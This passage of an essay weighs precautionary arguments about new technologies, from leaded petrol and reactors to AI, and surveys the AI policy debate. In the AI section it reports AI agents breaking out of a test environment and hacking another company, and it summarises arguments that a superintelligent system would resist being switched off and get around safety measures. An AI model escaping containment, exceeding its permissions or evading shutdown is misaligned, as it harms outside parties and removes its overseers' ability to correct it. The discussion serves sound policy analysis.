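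A small trial does better still if it reveals as much as full use would. Suppose a tenth of the country adopts the technology now, for a gain of 1 in the first period. In the second, everyone adopts it if it is safe, which adds an expected gain of 8. If it is not safe, the trial area is stuck with a loss of 6, which subtracts 1.2 in expectation. The total is 7.8. But this works only if the trial can detect the harm. The 1926 committee's study of 252 adults over seven months could not have found a small loss of intelligence in children, however carefully its members had looked.

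### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a technology that could speed up growth across a whole economy. They had generative AI in mind, though little in the mathematics is specific to it. They make these assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster.
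- The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster.
- If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that adopted the technology cannot go back.
- The more capable the technology is, the more damage it does.
- People learn about the danger as time passes, however many sectors have adopted the technology.

In their example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. If disaster struck, half of the sectors that had adopted the technology by then would be unable to switch back, and each of those would suffer damage worth one to five times the output it gets from the technology.

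The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and faster later. Under this policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. A more promising technology should therefore spread more slowly when its potential damage is large.

This result comes from how the economists discount future output, at 4 per cent a year. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology at 2.6 per cent has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the present value is 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or 500. Faster growth makes a permanent mistake about seven times as bad, while most of the benefits lie so far ahead that a short delay hardly affects them. With a discount rate of 6 per cent, the two figures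 would be about 29 and 45. The 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that people know very little about the true values.

They also find that companies adopt a new technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, as the sellers of leaded petrol did. A tax on each sector could correct this. If officials don't know enough to set such taxes, they can help somewhat by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low.

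Changing some of the assumptions would weaken or reverse these conclusions. When the damage is smaller than the benefit, adoption should be faster if growth is faster, though gradual adoption is still best. If regulators can prevent the harmful uses, adopting quickly may be right. The assumption about how people learn of harms matters most. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people discover harms mainly by using a technology, they should generally adopt it sooner, so that they can find and respond to the harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to schools as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

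In both Gans's argument and the earlier example, adopting now beat waiting when only use could reveal the harm. But use reveals a harm only if somebody measures it. Americans used leaded petrol for forty years and learned very little about what it did to them, then learned a great deal in ten years of using less. By contrast, Rasmussen's team had identified the main dangers of reactors before Three Mile Island, mostly through analysis. How far a society should rely on use to reveal harm depends on how much it can find out in other ways, which varies by technology.

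### Could any technology be called ruinous?

Acemoglu and Lensman find that even when the expected damage is small, some chance of very large damage justifies a longer wait. But people can imagine such a chance for almost anything. A new vaccine might have an effect that nobody sees for thirty years, or a particle accelerator might create something that swallows the Earth. If imagining a disaster is enough to trigger strict precaution, the rule forbids almost everything, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

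Taleb and colleagues answer some versions of this. Their rule does not apply to crossing the road, a favorite example of people who say that nothing is ever safe, because a pedestrian's death does not spread to the rest of humanity. Nor does it require anyone to act as if the Loch Ness monster exists, since the monster could harm only people at Loch Ness. They believe that experts can often tell whether harm could spread by studying how a system is connected, without estimating a probability. Their answer does not cover the accelerator, where the imagined harm is global by definition.

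A better reply is to ask how the disaster would happen and then check whether it could. Bostrom's paper describes the first atomic bomb test as the first existential risk that people created, because some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this by trial and error, so they calculated how quickly the burning air would lose energy and concluded that the fire would die out. Physicists later answered fears about particle accelerators by pointing out that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years. They also cited the Moon's survival of such collisions, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

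Calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American physicists overlooked a reaction in one of the materials of a hydrogen bomb, and it exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted. If experts calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated risk. Independent teams can reduce the chance of a mistake by checking each other's work. Nobody outside the industry did this for lead between 1926 and the 1960s.

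Refusing a technology can also carry a risk of ruin, which a rule aimed only at new technologies would miss. Suppose a new method of making vaccines had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, but would reduce the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Using it would lower the total risk from 10 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, so someone who cared only about avoiding ruin should use it.

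## Can the record of past technologies guide decisions about new ones?

People often can't calculate whether a new technology might be ruinous, so many of them rely on past experience. Societies adopted cars, aircraft and nuclear power, and civilisation survived all three. Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how reassuring that record is.

Suppose someone gives equal odds to the hypothesis that no technology of this kind is ruinous and the hypothesis that each has a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin.

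1. If none is ruinous, the chance of surviving three is 100 per cent.
2. If each has a 10 per cent chance of causing ruin, the chance of surviving three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.
3. After three survivals, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis is 0.73 ÷ (1 + 0.73), or about 42 per cent.

Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, a safe one in which no transformative technology is ruinous and a dangerous one in which each has a 10 per cent chance of being ruinous. Three successes lower the probability of the dangerous hypothesis only from 50 to 42 per cent, and the chance that the next technology is ruinous only from 5 to 4.2 per cent. It would take 28 successes to bring the probability of the dangerous hypothesis below 5 per cent.

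A past technology counts as a success only if it might have been ruinous. An optimist could easily reach 28 successes by adding railways, refrigerators and so on. But nobody thinks the bicycle, for example, could have ended civilisation, so surviving it is no evidence about technologies that could. The same is probably true of the car, which would shorten the list of cars, aircraft and nuclear power.

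### If nobody would be left to notice

The record of past technologies cannot include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this kind of omission makes the past look safer than it was. They were writing about natural disasters, such as giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it.

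Suppose that 50 of 100 Earth-like planets have an eruption, and that people survive on only five of those 50. That leaves 55 planets with people who can study the past, and those on only five of them, or 9 per cent, will find an eruption. The true chance was 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would never find one in their planet's past, however dangerous the planet was. By this reasoning, surviving three technologies is no evidence against ruin, and the probability of the dangerous hypothesis stays at 50 per cent.

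Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people should go by the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have found that humanity had died out, so she reasonably takes its survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts should conclude the same. If the planets example included 100 more planets where eruptions never happen, all 100 would still have people, compared with 55 of the dangerous ones, so anyone who is around to ask would be more likely to live on a safe planet.

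The dispute continues, partly because it involves an odd question about what people should believe before they know who they are. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the original argument against three objections. A blog post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, argues against it, including the version in which surviving the Cold War is no evidence that nuclear war was unlikely. Thomas seems to have the better argument, but it hardly matters who is right, because with only three technologies the choice is between 42 and 50 per cent.

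It matters much more for long records. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, a longer record than any technology has. Thomas calculates that this record supports a natural extinction risk of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000.

### Lists that leave out the failures

Thomas also describes a kind of selection that does mislead. A man looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already lived to 100. He could have tested it by choosing people when they were young and following them.

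People who cite cars and aircraft tend to choose their examples from technologies that are still in use. They leave out asbestos insulation, the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to fit children's shoes, and leaded petrol, which a newspaper defended in 1924 by comparing it with aircraft. They also leave out technologies that people gave up early, like the American supersonic airliner, and so miss the evidence that giving something up can sacrifice little. A fair test would start with every technology that looked both promising and dangerous in, say, 1925, and find out what became of each one.

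### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have their own lists of warnings that came to nothing. When the European Environment Agency was preparing its first collection of case studies, published in 2001, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates for later study, the millennium bug and the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea.

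The agency's 2013 collection tried to fill the gap. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. They looked for this evidence first from international panels, then from national agencies, then in scientific journals. They usually rejected a case if the experts disagreed.

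| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million Americans were vaccinated before reports of a rare nerve disease among them stopped the programme. The epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus began to spread, which would have harmed nobody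 if it never spread. The official in charge thought distributing the vaccine at that point would take too long.

The other three false alarms did less damage. American regulators required a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. They were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to be as bad as it had been the year before.

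### How far to trust the count

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), an earlier version of the study, concluded that worry about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. The count can't support such a strong conclusion, largely because the standard used leaves 32 cases, over a third of the total, undecided. If regulators had acted on all 32 and none of the risks turned out to be real, there would be 36 false alarms, more than the 28 real risks. That is unlikely, because the undecided cases include BSE, which did kill people, but with so many cases open the count can't show that false alarms are rare.

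In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objects to the "real" cases. He complains that the study treated cautious upper limits as true values, and took an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin had endangered them. The list of real risks also includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators regard as safe, although the European Union's food safety agency recommended a limit in 2017.

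Leaving out false alarms that led to no regulation makes sense in a study of regulation, but it hides some of the harm that false warnings do. In 1998 a paper about 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Many British parents refused it anyway, and in 2012 and 2013 doctors reported over a thousand cases of measles around Swansea, in Wales.

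The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental campaigners, raised this case in an article on Cambridge Network, though it wrongly said that the study had left the vaccine's safety undecided. Its other examples, which Hansen and Tickner did call undecided, are genetically modified crops and the fear that pollen from one kind of modified maize would kill monarch butterflies. Modified crops are the better counterexample because the European Union did restrict them, approving no new ones between 1998 and 2004. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that food from such crops was less safe than other food. Their effects on farmland are a separate question, and some weeds have become resistant to the weedkillers that farmers use with them.

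The definition also depends only on whether a risk existed, not on the harm done by the precaution. Reactors can melt down, so Germany's phase-out would not count as a false alarm, even though it probably killed far more people than it saved. Hansen and Tickner defend the American slowdown in reactor building partly by arguing that nuclear power was expensive and produced waste. They have a point about cost, but they are wrong to say that Rasmussen's estimates left out human error.

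Hansen and Tickner both favoured precaution before they began their study. Tickner had co-edited a book on how to put the principle into practice, and the European Environment Agency lists Hansen as an editor of the collection in which the study appeared. This doesn't make their verdicts wrong, and their opponents had commitments too. Nearly a third of the 88 cases appear in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health, which has taken money from industry.

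More fundamentally, the study's cases cannot establish its claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. The European Environment Agency chose them on the advice of its editors and advisers, rather than sampling all warnings and counting both kinds of mistake, and nearly all the cases are missed warnings.

The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to doing so. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged the warnings in 31 health controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed, and considered 18 valid and 13 mistaken. False alarms are therefore common, but his count doesn't show how often regulators act on them. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often right than those from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning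 received was unrelated to whether it was right.

### Warnings that people heeded

If people act on a warning in time, they prevent the harm, and the warning can later look mistaken. Nitrites stop deadly bacteria from growing in cured meat, but they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the American government ordered producers to use less nitrite in bacon and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within about a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of those chemicals. Two decades later, as Hansen and Tickner point out, critics listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

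Critics also listed the thinning of the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible, and the layer is now slowly recovering. When NASA scientists later modelled a world without that agreement, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Airlines likewise acted on the forecast of weekly air crashes, so it was not foolish just because it did not come true.

Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can say that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs checking. The best way to check is to look at places that ignored the warning. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January, even in Italy and Russia, where people had prepared much less. Some of the repairs were certainly necessary, but much of the money probably wasn't well spent.

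### Cases of restraint

The same check gives the opposite answer for thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from 1957, often to pregnant women. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration repeatedly refused to approve it because she thought the safety data were poor. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the maker had given out samples. Kelsey had worried at first about nerve damage in adults, but by insisting on better evidence she also prevented a harm she had not originally foreseen.

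In 1974 biologists who had learned to move genes between species asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, in case they created dangerous microbes. At a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated, and human insulin made by modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. The original fears now look exaggerated, but the pause was a worthwhile precaution even if the danger wasn't real, because it delayed the work by less than a year.

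The United States gave up biological weapons altogether when President Nixon ended its programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them. The treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had given up little, which probably made its decision easier to keep to.

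These are hand-picked cases too. They show that restraint sometimes works and can be cheap, but not how often.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before people may ignore a warning about it. He was responding to an editorial that dismissed the dangers of artificial intelligence, but he thinks the rule applies to anything hazardous. Under this rule, people need much stronger evidence to dismiss a warning of disaster than to investigate it.

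His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers put the risk of disaster at one in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, found that working engineers put it at closer to one in 100.

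The shuttles flew 24 times without a disaster before one exploded. That record was only weak evidence against the engineers' estimate, because the chance of 24 safe flights was still 79 per cent if the engineers were right. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates should have given the engineers' figure a probability of 44 per cent after those flights and over 99 per cent after the explosion. The single failure was far more informative than the 24 successes, but nobody can use such evidence if the failure is ruinous.

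Price's rule is for deciding when to take a risk seriously, which requires meeting a lower standard than giving up a technology does. Suppose a $10 million investigation would let people prevent a disaster, and that each life is worth $14.2 million, the US government's figure.

| | Disaster that kills 1,000 people | Disaster that kills 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the lives lost | $14.2 billion | About $114 quadrillion |
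| Investigate if the chance is above | 1 in 1,420 | About 1 in 11 billion |
| Accept a ban costing $1 trillion if the chance is above | Never | About 1 in 114,000 |

For the larger disaster, justifying the ban takes a probability 100,000 times as high as justifying the investigation does. These thresholds also assume that the ban would work and create no risks of its own.

Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species. The limit should be far lower by his own rule, because an air crash kills only a few hundred people. His rule also includes no method for estimating such a small probability, and people who cannot estimate it may end up investigating every disaster anyone can imagine.

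### What makes a precedent relevant

A past technology is useful as a precedent if it resembles the new one in the features that decided how well people could cope with its harms. The most important features are how bad the worst case is, how quickly the harm spreads compared with how quickly people can respond, whether people can undo the harm, and who controls the technology.

| | Cars | Airliners | Reactors |
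| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst single accident so far | Up to a few hundred deaths | 583 deaths | Over 100,000 people forced from their homes |
| Speed | Crashes are separate, but laws can take decades | Regulators can ground a model within days | Fallout can spread before people leave |
| Reversibility | New models can be safer, but cities stay built for driving | Engineers can repair a grounded model | Some land stays empty for decades |
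| Who controls it | A few makers and over a billion drivers | A few makers and licensed airlines | Licensed owners and governments |

The scale of the worst case matters most. If people can survive it, slow responses and divided control make mistakes more harmful but still leave time to correct them. If they can't, a good record with smaller dangers offers little guidance. Even when the worst case is modest, the other features can rule out a comparison. Aircraft were a poor precedent for leaded petrol, for example, because people notice a crash at once but not slow poisoning.

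Gene drives, a current example, are engineered genetic changes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so a small release could alter or wipe out a whole species of mosquito. Researchers hope to use them against malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. The benefit could be as large as the car's, and many people could die without it. But the worst case would be damage to wild species across a continent, and nobody could recall the mosquitoes as a car maker recalls a faulty model. One country could also make the decision for all its neighbours, since mosquitoes cross borders. Cars are therefore a poor guide to releasing a gene drive in the wild, though they may be a fair guide to testing one in a sealed cage, where people can still destroy every mosquito if something goes wrong.

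## How is the argument used about artificial intelligence?

People on both sides of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) cite cars, aircraft and nuclear technology. Few of them dispute steps 1 to 4 of the argument, because hardly anyone thinks a society should forgo every technology with serious foreseeable harms. They disagree about step 5, mostly about its unstated premise that the new technology resembles the old ones in whatever made correction possible. Gates assumed the premise when he wrote that people had managed such risks before, but others have since defended or attacked it.

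### Jensen Huang on engineering

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. In July 2026 he came close to arguing step 5 in its pure form. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that he urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised, and that he thought scaring workers and companies away from using AI was more dangerous.

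In September, Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that he still called safety concerns legitimate. He considers safety an engineering problem that companies should solve under existing laws. A few weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should slow down if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

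Huang gave more detail when he and the journalist Ezra Klein discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Dina (2026) reports in *Don't ship the product* that Huang saw two engineering faults: the testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had successfully taught the agents which ways of reaching a goal were off limits. He said that companies should not release what they cannot control, and that if they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

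Huang wants companies to find the faults before release. This is much more cautious than Gates's history of the car, which people sold first and made safer later. Huang and people who want new laws disagree about whether companies will do this without being forced to. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter that describes intense competitive pressure on companies not to slow down alone. Huang replied that nobody is pushing the companies to release untested products.

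The history of the car counts against Huang's argument, because American car makers decided that safety did not sell and changed little until Congress acted. Huang also points out that companies are liable for unsafe products. But, as with reactors, liability works only for damage that a company can pay for.

He says Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into checking its designs, while most AI companies put 80 per cent into making their systems more capable. He expects AI companies to reverse that ratio. But a chip maker has an unusually strong reason to check its work, because nobody can repair a faulty chip once it is sold. Intel set aside $475 million in 1994 to replace processors that produced errors in division. By contrast, if an AI company's agents hack somebody else, the victim bears much of the loss.

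Huang said it was irresponsible of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to put the chance that AI destroys society at 10 per cent. He noted that Hinton had once wrongly advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Huang is right that no accident record supports Hinton's figure, but none supports zero either, and Huang's own figure covers only the years to 2030.

### Thierer and Hayek

In September 2026, Thierer, who defended permissionless innovation in 2014, applied the economist Friedrich Hayek's ideas to AI in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. Hayek warned against the "pretence of knowledge", the belief that experts understand society well enough to direct it. Thierer thinks that proposals for pauses, licences and government "kill switches" repeat this mistake. Much of the debate is about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human goals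 and values. Thierer asks whose values these would be and who would have authority to impose them.

That is an equally serious question whether a government or a few companies control the most powerful AI systems. But the argument does not rule out all restrictions. Hayek's planner fails because he needs to know what millions of people want and can do. An official who delays the release of one AI system until outsiders have tested it needs to know far less. The builders also lack knowledge, since a company that cannot specify human values cannot be sure how its system will behave.

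Hayek thought markets correct mistakes because bad firms fail and better ones replace them. This process works only if people survive the mistakes. Thierer accepts precaution against irreversible catastrophes, so his dispute with people who want a pause is largely about whether AI could cause one.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the premise that AI resembles earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and people choosing to use those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change outside it.

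If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, people will have time to notice harms and respond. They therefore recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with research to reduce uncertainty. They argue that if AI turns out to be normal, drastic measures against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make things much worse, because they would worsen inequality, one of the usual harms of such a technology.

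They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate probabilities. That is reasonable for a forecast, but it isn't enough for deciding whether to risk ruin. A person could agree that AI will most likely spread slowly and still want precautions against a one-in-twenty chance that it won't.

Slow adoption also gives less protection if harm can begin before anyone adopts a system, or if nobody can withdraw the system afterwards. The agents that Dina describes hacked Hugging Face during a test, so an AI system can harm outsiders while its makers are still testing it. Some companies, such as Moonshot in China, publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, and cannot recall the weights as a car maker recalls a faulty car.

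### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reject the premise outright. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write an AI system's goals into it. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour improves, so they don't know what it will pursue in new circumstances.
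2. A system far more capable than people, with goals even somewhat different from theirs, would do better at those goals if people could not switch it off or compete with it for resources.
3. Before that point, engineers can only test systems that are too weak to defeat them.
4. The first real test is therefore on a system that can, and if it fails, nobody is left to try again.

They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. NASA lost a Mars orbiter in 1999 because one team used metric units and another did not, a trivial mistake that nobody could correct by the time it mattered.

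The main disagreement is whether failures in weaker AI systems teach people what they need to know about stronger ones. The Hugging Face incident looks like the kind of small accident that made flying safer, since people found out about it, survived it and could study it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a remedy for a weak system may fail on one that is clever enough to get around it. Nobody can settle this from the record of aircraft, because aircraft can't try to get around safety measures. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident of disaster than their evidence seems to allow, because the second step of the argument depends on how training shapes goals, which researchers understand poorly. But precaution can be justified even if disaster is far from certain.

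They want an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence and requires monitoring of even fairly small collections of advanced chips. They would allow superintelligence once people knew how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. This is technically a delay, but it has no end date, and among well-known positions it is one of the closest to giving up the technology.

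### Pacing and conditions

Most of the people now asking governments to act want much less than giving up the technology. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from AI company employees, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers want the ability to slow down, which is worth having even if nobody uses it.

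In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, called for a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, describes a comparison with cars that he made at a conference in San Francisco. Amodei thought that if a rival's car has an accident, perhaps because of its brakes, a car maker should examine its own safety record, even if it believes that record is the best. 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*, a Korean news report, adds that he next wanted common standards for the industry and cooperation between countries. He said pacing did not mean halting. By his estimate, people are getting only 5 to 10 per cent of the potential value of AI, so its use could keep spreading in the meantime.

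Anthropic has committed to having independent evaluators inside the company, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Internationally, Amodei would start with safety standards shared by democratic countries and seek wider agreement later. Those steps depend on rival companies and governments, so one company can do little about them alone. The signers of the letter said much the same about slowing down.

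Huang suspects the motives of the chief executives who want a slowdown. Dina reports that he told Klein he had never heard executives ask for relief from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they could pace themselves. Companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could also agree to keep prices high or newcomers out. This danger is a reason for governments to supervise any such agreement and limit it to safety, but it does not show that slowing down would be useless.

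Slashdot quotes several other critics who deny that there is a serious catastrophic harm to foresee. The investor Michael Burry argues that current systems are nothing like general intelligence, and that warnings of danger help companies sell shares. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, thinks talk of extinction distracts from actual harms such as autonomous weapons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, recalls that in 2019 Amodei thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish.

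GPT-2 is a fair example of an exaggerated warning. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, at first withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the system to mass-produce fake news. It released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did very little harm, and a mistaken fear of fake news is weak evidence about the risks of much more capable systems.

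The table shows how each party regards the premise of similarity and what it wants.

| | Can people correct mistakes with AI as they did with earlier technologies? | Response to the most capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang | Yes, if engineers test it properly | Companies hold back unsafe products under existing law |
| Thierer | Better than central planners could prevent them | No pauses or licences |
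| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, because it spreads slowly | Resilience instead of drastic measures |
| Signers of the letter | Not if companies must race each other | Tools for an international slowdown |
| Amodei | Only with more time and outside checks | Outside evaluators, common standards and a slower pace |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, because the first serious mistake is final | A worldwide halt |

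Only the position in the last row comes close to giving up the technology. Saying that nobody banned the car is therefore at most a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, not to Amodei.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern bombs, arms races and treaties. Only a fairly new group covers the regulation of nuclear power, often alongside that of aviation, medicines and finance.

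That group treats reactors as a precedent for setting conditions on a technology. Some of its members want AI developers to show beforehand that certain risks are below a fixed threshold, as reactor owners must. Like the Wingspread statement, this puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also sets a definite standard. Others study how nuclear law assigns liability and requires insurance, or how airlines and power companies report near misses. One suggestion is that AI companies decide in advance which events they must report, so that nobody can explain an incident away.

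The comparison with nuclear technology fails in several places:

- Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect.
- Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI.
- After Hiroshima everyone knew what the danger was, but people still disagree about the dangers of AI.
- AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike a bomb, and it develops faster than institutions usually respond.

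Several researchers suggest controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium, since chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. Hatz notes that these researchers admit two weaknesses: chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and nothing in nuclear history corresponds to publishing a trained model's weights.

She argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would preserve America's lead. People designing an AI treaty can learn from that failure even if they don't think AI is like a bomb. The proposal also shows that governments will sometimes discuss very ambitious measures.

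This defence works for warnings and for ideas, but it doesn't support the argument that people managed nuclear power and will therefore manage AI, which holds only if the two are alike in the relevant ways. The review also covers only research that discusses nuclear history in some depth and makes recommendations, so it doesn't show how well politicians and executives use the comparison.

### How much risk is growth worth?

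Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much danger people should accept in return for wealth. In his simplest model, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. When the society stops, the danger ends and people keep what they have gained.

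1. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.
2. One more year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption. It also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, which is as bad as losing *v* per cent of consumption.
3. People should therefore continue as long as *v* is below 10.
4. Jones puts *v* at about 6 today, based on what people pay for safety, so they should start.
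5. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them but staying alive does not, so *v* rises until it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, *v* is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which takes 40 years if consumption grows by 10 per cent a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. The other rows of the table assume that each doubling is worth less than the one before.

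| Value of each doubling, compared with the previous one | *v* | Years of AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 6 + ln *c* | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half | 7*c* − 1 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

People who agree completely about the technology could therefore accept a one in three or a one in fifty chance of extinction, depending on how much they value being very rich. In the second row, even unlimited wealth tomorrow would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of at most one in seven. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the limit on *v* would be 5, and nobody in the table should start.

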